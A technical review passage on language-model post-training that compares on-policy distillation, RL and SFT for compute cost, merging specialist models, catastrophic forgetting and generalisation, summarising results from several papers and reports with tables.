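2. The teacher computes the probability it would have given to each of those tokens. Because the text already exists, the teacher can process every position in one pass, which is much cheaper than writing a rollout of its own.
3. Each token gets the advantage ln p(teacher) − ln p(student).
4. An RL update makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative ones less likely.

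Suppose that at one position in its text, the student guesses 90% of the time and says "I'm not sure" 10% of the time, while the teacher would guess 10% of the time and hedge 90% of the time. A guess then scores ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20 and a hedge scores +2.20. Averaged over what the student writes, the score is 0.9 × (−2.20) + 0.1 × 2.20 = −1.76, which is the negative of the reverse KL from the student to the teacher. Training therefore minimises reverse KL at each position in the student's own text.

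| Method | Who writes the training text | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model | Every token |
| RL | The student | One score per rollout |
| On-policy distillation | The student | Every token |

Unlike RL with a KL penalty, this objective contains neither a reward nor the base model, so the student that best satisfies it is an exact copy of the teacher. The developer gets whatever prior the teacher has, including its faults.

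Thinking Machines illustrates the scores with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because ice melts. The student treated it as an arithmetic problem and got it wrong. The teacher mainly penalized the tokens that began a misleading line of reasoning. The wrong answer received little or no penalty because it followed predictably from the text before it.

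When a teacher grades every token, the model can learn from a single failed rollout, unlike in GRPO, and the rollout doesn't have to be finished. NVIDIA's report on its largest open model, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), found no benefit from using more than one rollout per prompt.

### What it costs

The best-known compute comparison is in Alibaba's "Qwen3 Technical Report". The report compares two ways of improving an 8-billion-weight model that had already learned from a teacher's written solutions. The table gives scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

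| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher for a tenth of the GPU-hours. A developer without a suitable teacher would have to add the cost of training one.

Thinking Machines tried to reproduce this result and compared the method with further SFT. It first finetuned an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 base model on 400,000 prompts with a larger model's answers, after which the model scored 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts. The company estimated that SFT would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%, extrapolating from the first 400,000 rather than running the extra training. The table gives the estimated compute in floating-point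 operations (single steps of arithmetic).

| Route from 60% to 70% | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| More SFT (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

If the developer already has the 2 million demonstrations, SFT takes 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, all by the student. Distillation takes 1.66 × 10²⁰ for the student and teacher together, so SFT needs about 9 times as much compute. If the teacher still has to write the demonstrations, SFT takes 4.9 × 10²¹ operations, about 30 times as many as distillation. Both ratios depend on the extrapolation and cover only the last ten points. The distilled model also needed the first 400,000 demonstrations, which took more compute than the distillation.

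In a second experiment, Thinking Machines trained a base model with RL, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps, where RL had needed 70, and used 50 to 100 times less compute, not counting the RL that produced the teacher. The company suggests that RL spends most of its compute searching for a good strategy, and that copying a strategy takes little compute once someone has found it. If no capable teacher exists, the developer still has to do the search.

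The method also needs few prompts. The company repeated the copying experiment with a single mathematics problem. The student generated 5,120 rollouts over 20 training steps and roughly matched its teacher on AIME 2024. RL on one repeated problem often leads a model to memorise the answer, whereas the teacher's scores cover every step of the reasoning. But this teacher was an RL-trained version of the student, and one problem would probably not be enough to pass on knowledge the student lacked.

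### Merging specialists into one model

Developers now often use teachers no larger than the student. Training one skill after another with RL tends to erode the earlier ones, and training them all together can improve one at the expense of another. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) proposed an alternative called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. After a general round of SFT, the developer trains several specialists separately, mostly with RL, in areas such as mathematics, coding and safety. The SFT model then becomes the student and replies to prompts from every area, and the matching specialist scores each reply.

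Other developers soon adopted the idea. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek used it with more than ten teachers to replace the mixed RL stage of its previous model. NVIDIA used eleven kinds of specialist for Nemotron 3 Ultra. In *GLM-5* (2026), the teachers were checkpoints from earlier training stages, and they helped restore skills that later stages had eroded.

The specialists can be trained for behavioural tendencies as well as skills. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging an expert in reasoning and agent tasks with one trained for helpfulness, safety and conversation. One of NVIDIA's specialists had learned to abstain when unsure, and it scored 87.0 on a test of avoiding made-up facts. The student's score on that test rose from 46.3 before the merger to 78.7 after it, which closed about 80% of the gap to the specialist.

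*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with other ways of merging, using three specialists and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. The last column shows the share of each specialist's improvement that the merged model kept, averaged over the three areas. "Task arithmetic" adds up the weight changes from each specialist's training.

| Method | AIME 2026 | Instructions (IFBench) | Software (SWE-bench Verified) | Gain kept |
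|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 54.5% | 42.7% | 35.8% | 0% |
| Separate specialists | 63.7% | 78.4% | 51.2% | 100% |
| RL on everything together | 63.8% | 75.0% | 48.8% | 88% |
| RL on one area after another | 61.9% | 77.1% | 47.8% | 78% |
| SFT on the specialists' outputs | 63.4% | 81.0% | 45.8% | 82% |
| Averaging the weights | 59.6% | 53.7% | 39.6% | 33% |
| Task arithmetic | 64.0% | 78.2% | 48.8% | 86% |
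| On-policy distillation | 65.3% | 77.9% | 50.4% | 94% |

On-policy distillation did slightly better overall. However, RL on everything together scored slightly higher on AIME 2025, and the software and instruction tests ran only once per task. SFT did best on IFBench but kept only 65% of the gain in software, where a task can take up to 50 turns. Compounding errors could explain the software loss, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model merged from twelve specialists, gives the same reason for avoiding SFT at this stage.

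*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found that, across four models and two sets of tasks, on-policy distillation did not consistently recover more of the specialists' abilities than carefully tuned SFT on their outputs. For an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, it also took 14.8 and 23.1 times as many GPU-hours as SFT.

The two comparisons have different starting points, which may be why this result looks like the reverse of Thinking Machines' saving. Thinking Machines' student had already made the easy early gains from SFT, and each further point needed far more data. A specialist that began as a copy of the student may be much easier to imitate. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) cites evidence that SFT on specialists' correct answers recovers most of the gain when the specialists have stayed close to the student. A developer merging such models should probably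 try SFT first, since it takes so little compute.

Developers also disagree about how much of the teacher's output to use. The procedure described above uses one number per position, the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote. *DeepSeek-V4* argues that this makes training noisy and often unstable, so it compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary instead. NVIDIA tried similar comparisons in preliminary experiments and got worse results on some agent tasks. Ma and colleagues found little difference between using the single token and using the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, as long as student and teacher had the same origin.

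### What the student must already be able to do

Like RL, on-policy distillation can reinforce only what the student already generates. The teacher's scores may also be less reliable on text very different from its own outputs.

NVIDIA had this problem because it had developed the student and several specialists in parallel, with different SFT data. To fix it, NVIDIA ran a brief round of SFT on examples from the specialists' training data before distillation. The table gives scores on office work, difficult web searches and very hard exam questions.

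| Test | Before | Distillation only | Brief SFT, then distillation | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (office work) | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp (web searches) | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

The brief SFT made a large difference on the first two tests and almost none on the exam. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* attributes this to the exam specialist's extra training on 40 billion tokens, mostly reasoning written by a DeepSeek model. The specialist had gained abilities from this training, but the student rarely produced the kind of reasoning that would have let the specialist pass them on. This is an interpretation, but it fits Thinking Machines' proposal that SFT first makes new outputs possible and on-policy distillation then selects among them.

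A stronger teacher can make the student worse. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with a much larger Qwen3 model that was better at mathematics. At the start, the reverse KL between student and teacher was about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 for the original specialist. The student's AIME 2026 score ended at 51.6%, down from 54.5% before this training. When the team used the teacher's top 64 tokens, training collapsed and the score fell to 0.4%.

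Yet Thinking Machines' student improved even though its teacher was also a separately trained model. The student had first done SFT on 400,000 prompts with answers from a model similar to the teacher, which probably brought the student's distribution closer to the teacher's. A developer can check how close the two distributions are before training by measuring the reverse KL on a few hundred of the student's rollouts, although nobody has established a safe threshold.

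### When the teacher is the same model with a hint

The teacher can also be a copy of the student with extra text in its prompt. The student generates a response without the extra text, the copy scores each token with it, and training moves the student's predictions towards the copy's. If this works, the student behaves as though the extra text were always in its prompt. This is the most direct way to move a prompted prior into the weights, and it needs no stronger model or demonstrations.

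Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, trained its Composer 2.5 model this way. It inserted a hint describing the desired behaviour and trained the model to behave the same way without the hint (Hugging Face, *Distillation in 2026 (so far)*, 2026).

*EDGE-OPD* (Lazaridis, Bates and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary self-distillation failed to teach a 4-billion-weight Nemotron model a new name, a task that might seem ideal for the method because the hint is short and applies to every conversation. The hint was a paragraph stating that the assistant was "EdgeRunner AI", after the company where the researchers work. When tested without the paragraph on 12 questions such as "Who are you?", with five answers to each, the trained model never gave the new name.

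The student never wrote the name, so the teacher never scored it. If the student gives the name a probability of one in a million where the prompted copy gives it 90%, the advantage is large, ln(0.9/0.000001) = 13.7, but the student writes the name only about once in a million attempts. Forward KL over the whole vocabulary would in principle avoid this problem, because the copy's 90% would enter the loss whether or not the student wrote the name.

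The team's solution was to use guided rollouts. The student wrote half of the rollouts with the paragraph in view, and training then raised the probability of the same words without it. This brings the method closer to SFT on the model's own prompted answers. Every version with guided rollouts learned the name, but their best checkpoints used it in only 52% to 67% of answers. Scores on AIME 2025 showed no clear loss. Lazaridis and colleagues also tried training only on tokens that the paragraph had made more likely, but this did not improve the naming rate.

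Hints that differ from prompt to prompt, such as the solution to each problem, have another drawback. The student can pick up the copy's style, but it can't reproduce how the copy uses a solution that the student has never seen. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tested such hints on five models that reason at length before answering. All five became less accurate on three mathematics competitions, by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points on average. The table gives the smallest model's average accuracy after different kinds of distillation.

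| Teacher for the 1.7-billion-weight model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| 8-billion-weight model, problem only | 39.2% |
| 8-billion-weight model with the solution | 35.0% |
| Copy of the student with the solution | 30.8% |

The larger teacher helped until the team showed it the solution, so the damage came from the hint rather than from on-policy distillation itself. The damage appeared mainly when the models were allowed long answers. The team tested three of the models at shorter limits. With 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, these three did as well as before or better, but at 32,000 and above they no longer gained from the extra length.

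Reasoning models often catch their own errors by stopping to reconsider, with words such as "wait", "but" or "maybe". A teacher that can see the solution gives these words a low probability, because the solution leaves little uncertainty about the answer. In one rollout that went on to reach the correct answer, a "but" received an advantage of −12.7. Training the smallest model with the larger teacher and the solution reduced its use of "wait" from 3.9 to 2.5 times per 1,000 tokens, while training with the same teacher without the solution left the rate almost unchanged. Kaur and colleagues do not claim that this drop caused the loss of accuracy, but it is a warning for developers who want a model to express doubt.

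Showing the copy only the final answer did less harm than showing it the full solution. Switching off long reasoning during training avoided almost all of the loss in the one model where the team tried it, even though the model was tested with long reasoning back on. Models without long reasoning were also at less risk of harm, and two of them improved slightly on a number puzzle. Cursor's short hints may work because, like the final answers, they give the copy less information that the student lacks.

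## Which methods keep what the model could already do?

Training a model on one task can weaken abilities that the task doesn't use, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a model finetuned on a company's product range may get worse at following instructions. RL usually causes less forgetting than SFT, though researchers disagree about why. Some recent results suggest that a well-chosen learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) can prevent much of the forgetting.

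### RL and SFT at equal gains

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) finetuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare RL and SFT at equal success on the new task. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, coding and instruction following, and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

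RL improved the models on the new task and hardly changed their older scores, while SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by losing older abilities. The loss was steepest in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large drop on older tasks. Using a larger model did not avoid the problem in chemistry, where SFT produced the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The SFT data were correct answers from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The table gives results for the two larger models in percentage points. "Loss" is the average drop on tasks other than the one trained on, so a negative loss is an improvement.

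| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT loss | RL gain | RL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

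Some of these losses may be changes in how the model responds rather than in what it can do. After SFT on the arithmetic puzzles, the Llama model's win rate on a test of ordinary chat fell from 41.6% to zero. A model that had only become less capable would still win occasionally, so it was probably answering everything as if it were a puzzle. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a fast process that changes what a model outputs and a slow one that erodes its internal representations. After the outputs have changed but before the representations have eroded, a different prompt can often restore a lost ability.

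SFT also seems to cause deeper changes. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how similarly the models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training, on a scale where 1 means no change. The RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56, although both did about equally well on the new task.

### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of training method. The best they found was the KL divergence from the starting model to the finetuned one, measured on prompts from the new task, so a developer can estimate it without data from the older tasks.

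They tested this most thoroughly on a toy task, because small networks can be trained to convergence hundreds of times. The network is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. They first trained the network on this task and on recognising items of clothing, using only 500 images of each. They then finetuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot of the clothing task.

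Many policies solve the digit task perfectly, but some are much closer to the starting network than others. Suppose that for a picture of an even digit, the network initially gives each even answer 16% and each odd answer 4%. The table shows three policies that always answer correctly. It measures their distance from the starting network with the reverse KL, from the new policy to the old one, because the forward KL is infinite if the new policy gives any of the old answers zero probability.

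| Answers after training | Reverse KL |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | ln(1/0.16) = 1.83 |
| 0 or 4, equally often | ln(0.5/0.16) = 1.14 |
| All five even digits, equally often | ln(0.2/0.16) = 0.22 |

One SFT dataset labels every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another uses two labels for each parity. The labels in both datasets are correct, but they teach the network an arbitrary preference it didn't have before. RL rewards all five even answers equally, so it doesn't teach the network to prefer one of them.

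In the toy task, the forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and RL and SFT runs fell on the same curve. The reverse KL explained 93%, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, the forward KL explained 71%.

If KL is what matters, SFT should do well on a dataset designed to keep KL small. One such dataset samples its labels from the starting network's own probabilities, after removing the wrong answers and rescaling the rest (the table's last row). SFT on this dataset forgot even less than RL, because the dataset specifies the closest solution exactly, while RL only tends towards it. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network also matched RL's trade-off, so in the toy task the distribution being learned mattered more than the algorithm.

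Shenfeld and colleagues ran RL without a KL penalty, so the objective did not require the model to stay close to the starting model. They argue that it stays close because RL can reinforce only outputs the model already produces. They prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards, a basic form of RL converges to the correct policy nearest the starting one. The proof assumes conditions that neural networks don't generally meet.

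### Where the KL explanation is weaker

When Chen and colleagues pooled all their models, methods and tasks, they found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting. Squaring it gives 0.27, which is more comparable to Shenfeld and colleagues' R² of 0.71, although the latter comes from a fitted curve and a correlation assumes a straight line.

Pooling the tasks may also have lowered the figure. Chen and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights on correct answers it had written itself. When trained on general knowledge, the model ended with a KL of 39 and lost 34.6 points on other tasks. When trained on arithmetic puzzles, it ended with a KL of 797 but lost only 25.3 points. KL values from different tasks are evidently not on a common scale.

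Even within a task, a higher KL did not always mean a larger loss. On general knowledge, training the same model on the larger model's answers gave a higher KL, 48, but a smaller loss, 28.9 points. RL had both the smallest KL and the smallest loss in every tabulated comparison. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six results for each model and task. KL seems reliable for detecting large differences but not small ones.

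RL can preserve old behaviours even though it corresponds to minimising reverse KL, which tolerates a model dropping some of them. Chen and colleagues compared reverse KL with forward KL in a simulation using bell curves. When the policy was a single curve that had to move from old behaviour to new, reverse KL forgot slightly more. When the policy had two curves, reverse KL moved one towards the new behaviour and left the other almost untouched, while forward KL took probability from the old behaviour to cover the new. A large language model is probably more like the second case, because it already does many things. But reverse KL also caused forgetting when the new behaviour was too far from both curves.

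How much the model keeps depends on the target as well as the direction of KL. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that reverse KL preserves the old behaviour's share of the probability when the target includes that behaviour. In ordinary SFT, the target contains only the new examples. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) warns against attributing a result to the direction of KL alone when the comparison also changes the target.

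### Is it enough for the model to write its own examples?

Both teams concluded that RL forgets less because it trains on-policy. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task. Two trained on the model's own rollouts (on-policy) and two on text from elsewhere (offline). In each pair, only one method also learned from wrong answers. Both on-policy methods forgot little and both offline methods forgot much more, so learning from wrong answers was not the cause. Chen and colleagues found that removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases.

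However, a single batch of the model's own answers isn't enough to prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model, kept the correct ones and used them for SFT. In theory this is the ideal low-KL dataset from the toy task, but the models still forgot a lot. When they generated new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts, SFT achieved its usual gains with little or no forgetting.

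Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-32B with SFT on the model's own unfiltered answers to chat prompts. On average, such data should not change the model, but its instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. The company suggests that sampling noise is the cause. If a model chooses between two phrasings equally often, a batch of eight examples will contain exactly four of each only 27% of the time. Any other split pushes the model slightly toward one phrasing. After the model has shifted, the stored answers no longer match the distribution of answers it would now generate.

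The same noise may explain why the ideal dataset worked for digits but not for language. A few hundred samples can represent a choice among ten digits quite well, but five answers represent only very roughly all the answers a language model might give.

### Teaching a model company documents

RL is of little use for teaching a model facts it has never seen. Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, so it trained Qwen3-8B, which could already chat and follow instructions, on those documents.

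| Model | Questions about the company | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mix, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The chat data paired general prompts with Qwen3-8B's own answers, which preserved its chat ability better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. Chat data prevented most of the damage, but no mix kept the original 85%, not even one without documents. The model learned less about the company with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, and LoRA did not prevent the forgetting either.

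The company then distilled from the original Qwen3-8B on chat prompts, which restored nearly all of the instruction following. Accuracy on company questions also rose, from 36% to 41%, although the prompts had nothing to do with the company. Some of that knowledge must already have been in the weights without showing up in the model's answers. This was a single experiment on one model, but it is the clearest example of a developer adding knowledge and then repairing the damage.

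### Separating the learning rate from the source of the text

Comparisons of RL and SFT usually change several things at once, including the objective, the feedback and the source of the training text. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) used distillation to vary these factors separately. Llama teachers with 8 billion parameters trained 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. Either the student or the teacher wrote the rollouts, and the training loss was either forward or reverse KL. The team ran each combination at two learning rates, with three repeats, and tested the students on seven other benchmarks.

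At the lower learning rate, 1 × 10⁻⁵, the average score on those benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. These ranges cover both sources of rollouts and both directions of KL, so the learning rate mattered far more than the source of the rollouts. On the arithmetic task, forgetting grew steadily with the learning rate across the range tested, and students trained on the teacher's rollouts usually forgot slightly less than those trained on their own.

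The lower rate did not necessarily reduce accuracy on the new task. With forward KL, average accuracy was between 71% and 73% at both rates and with both kinds of rollout. Reverse KL was less reliable, with averages from 35% to 72%. A longer mathematics experiment, with 1,000 training steps and one run per setting, again showed little forgetting at the lower rate and clear forgetting at the higher one.

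The source of the rollouts did affect whether students kept their usual language. The team told a teacher to reason in Spanish and used it to train students that normally answered in English. Students that wrote their own rollouts and trained with reverse KL mostly kept answering in English, while nearly all the others switched to Spanish. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that English was still a plausible continuation of English text under the teacher, so the student could match the teacher without switching languages.

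### Training where the model actually goes

Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, gives another reason the source of the text could matter. A state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. Nie argues that RL and on-policy distillation do less damage to the model's other abilities because they correct the model in states it reaches by itself, which keeps the changes more local.

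The experiment used a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights, with school mathematics as the new task and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MMLU (general knowledge) as tests of older abilities. The "harsh" SFT run used five passes through the data and a high learning rate to cause forgetting.

| Training | School mathematics | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 30.0% | 43.6% |
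| Mild SFT | 51.2% | 29.5% | 44.4% |
| Harsh SFT | 42.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| On-policy distillation from the harsh SFT model | 46.6% | 27.5% | 43.0% |
| RL | 47.2% | 29.0% | 44.2% |

The distilled student beat its damaged teacher on all three tests. Nie takes this as evidence that the teacher still gave useful feedback on the student's text, even though the teacher's own answers had become worse. But on the two older tests the student scored between the teacher and the untrained model, which we would also expect if it had only partly copied the teacher.

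The harsh SFT model and the distilled student had drifted almost equally far from the starting model, as measured by their word use, but the SFT model forgot about four times as much. This is evidence against explaining forgetting with a single measure of distance, although this measure was much cruder than KL. The mild SFT run did as well as RL on the older tests and better in mathematics, so training on text the model did not generate is not harmful in itself. The experiment used only one small model, so it illustrates the idea but is a weak test of it.

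### How far do the findings conflict?

Piskorz and colleagues did not include RL in their test of forgetting, so their results do not contradict the finding that RL forgets less than SFT. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also found that RL preserved more of a model's internal circuits than SFT, although the model learned the new task more slowly with RL.

Students that wrote their own rollouts didn't forget less, which suggests that training on the model's own text isn't what prevents forgetting. The team got the same pattern when it repeated the arithmetic experiment with single sampled tokens instead of the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. This makes it less likely that the result arose because those probabilities make distillation gentler than SFT. The students had at most 1.5 billion weights, so the result may not hold for larger models.

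The learning rate doesn't fully explain the forgetting either. Chen and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter Llama at 5 × 10⁻⁶, half the lower rate in the distillation study, and it still lost 28 to 39 points after SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues tried SFT at rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ upwards and found a trade-off between learning and forgetting across that range. In some of Chen and colleagues' runs, a smaller rate reduced forgetting, but the model then learned less, even with more passes through the data.

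A lower learning rate can cause more forgetting. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that one pass over reasoning examples cut a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model's instruction-following score from 64.2% to 54.3% at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and to 40.5% at 1 × 10⁻⁵. At the lower rate, the model may have been only partway through a change that the higher rate completed sooner. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that models with longer pretraining tend to forget more, so a rate that was safe for one model may be too high for a successor pretrained for longer.

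*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) finds that SFT causes far less forgetting than earlier work reported if the developer chooses settings that work well for both new and old abilities. Choosing them for the new task alone can cause severe forgetting, both in SFT and in an on-policy form of self-distillation. RL is probably the safer default where a reward is available, but some of its reported advantage over SFT may come from how researchers tuned SFT.

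### What a developer can measure and adjust

The most reliable way to detect forgetting is to test the older abilities directly, including safety and ordinary chat, before and during training. In the distillation experiments, most of the forgetting happened within the first 50 of 150 steps, so a short trial can rule out a bad setting. Comparing several learning rates on both the new task and the older tests takes little more work than the usual search for the best score on the new task.

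KL divergence between the starting model and the new one is a useful warning sign of forgetting when there are too many older abilities to test. The developer samples replies from the starting model to prompts from the new task, then averages how much lower their log-probability is under the new model. The developer can reuse the replies for every later version, so each check requires only one pass over them. Chen and colleagues used 100 examples. The average helps compare runs on the same task, but no particular value is known to be safe.

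If SFT still causes too much forgetting, the developer can mix in material from earlier training. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that this helps most when the new data differ greatly from the pretraining data, which is also when models forget most. The amount needed varies. Thinking Machines needed at least 30% chat data to preserve most instruction following, whereas *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) preserved more of the model's safety training by adding new answers to 5% of the original safety prompts.

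Finding the right mix of general and new data can take a lot of compute. According to *Finetune Once* (2025), the best ratio depends on the subject, so developers have to search again for each one. Testing five ratios, from one to five parts of general data for each part of new data, means processing 20 times the new dataset in total. Developers who also control pretraining can include a little of the specialist data at that stage. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), models pretrained this way needed less finetuning and forgot less.

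For SFT on the model's own answers, generating a new set before each pass works better than using one set throughout and adds little compute. With any method, it's worth keeping the original weights, since they can serve as the teacher if an ability needs to be restored.

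## Which methods generalise beyond their training examples?

Since early 2025, the prevailing view has been that RL generalises to tasks unlike its training examples and SFT does not. Experiments from 2026 suggest that much of this difference came from giving SFT too little data or stopping it too soon.

### The claim that SFT memorises

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared SFT and RL on tasks whose rules changed between training and testing. In a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. In a navigation task, the model had to follow directions through city streets. It learned to turn using compass directions such as "northeast", then had to use directions such as "left" and "slightly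 right" in the test.

The team started with a short round of SFT on a Llama model with 11 billion weights, because without it RL made no progress in the card game. They then continued with either RL or more SFT, using equal compute for each. For the changed rules, the table shows the share of card games solved and the share of navigation steps taken correctly.

| Task | Before | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
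| Cards, described in words | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown in pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in words | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown in pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The results were similar when only the pictures changed. When models trained on black suits were tested on red ones, RL raised the success rate from 23.6% to 41.2%, and SFT lowered it to 13.7%.

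These results are better evidence that SFT can destroy flexibility than that RL creates it. Before the extra training, the model already took 80.8% of steps correctly with the new directions, so the fall to 1.3% is mostly forgetting. RL's gains under the new card rule were only 3 to 3.5 percentage points. Every training prompt also stated the same rule, so a model could learn to get every example right without reading it.

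The SFT data had one ideal answer per prompt. Chu and colleagues also tried examples that included mistakes and corrections, but SFT still did worse under the new rule. They concluded that the problem lay in SFT itself rather than in its data.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether training on mathematics helps with anything else. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same problems, one with SFT on correct solutions from Qwen3-32B and the other with RL that rewarded correct answers. Each figure in the table is the average of four tests.

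| Tests | Before | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks (such as following instructions) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

To compare models with different gains in mathematics, the team defined a transferability index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

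On the non-reasoning tasks, the index was +29 for RL and −41 for SFT. Relative gains give a lot of weight to tests with low starting scores, and nearly 90% of RL's total relative gain on these tasks came from one test of conversational questions, where its score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. Among more than 20 publicly available models, the team also found higher indices for those trained with RL, though these models differed in many other ways.

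Longer training can reverse the result for SFT. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* used the same base model and correct mathematics solutions from the same teacher, but made eight passes through the data. The two projects tested their models differently, so it is fairer to compare each project's results with its own starting score.

| Test | Huan and colleagues, before → after SFT | Eight passes, before → after SFT |
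|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6% → 55.9% | 44.1% → 63.3% |
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% → 21.9% | 37.5% → 55.1% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% → 42.3% | 64.2% → 68.9% |
| Spotting made-up facts (HaluEval) | 35.7% → 2.3% | 54.7% → 72.8% |

Scores on several of these tests fell early in training and later rose above their starting level. The model's answers became much longer during the fall and shorter again during the recovery, so a developer can use answer length as a quick check for whether training has stopped too early. Clear overfitting appeared mainly when training combined 16 passes with a high, constant learning rate.

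The recovery also depended on the data and the model. Training on a public set of lower-quality solutions reduced the 14-billion-parameter model's coding score from 37.5% to 20.4%. Training instead on long solutions to a simple arithmetic game raised it to 43.8%. Habits such as checking a step and going back after an error seem to transfer more than the subject matter does. Weaker models learned to write long answers but became little more accurate, even in mathematics.

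### Giving SFT as much data as RL

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, pointed to another imbalance, which is that RL usually trains on several attempts at each problem while SFT gets one correct solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other question sets, including ones on science, planning and Chinese-language exams. RL raised the average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8.

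With one correct solution per problem, SFT did about as well as RL in mathematics but worse in other subjects. In those subjects, SFT on solutions from the larger Qwen3-14B averaged 34.9, and SFT on solutions from the RL-trained model averaged 38.7. The best mix, with 70% from the RL-trained model and 30% from Qwen3-14B, reached 40.1. Solutions from a model close to the student therefore worked better than solutions from a stronger model. Piskorz and colleagues' distillation experiments suggest the same, since training on the student's own rollouts helped with harder variants of the arithmetic task.

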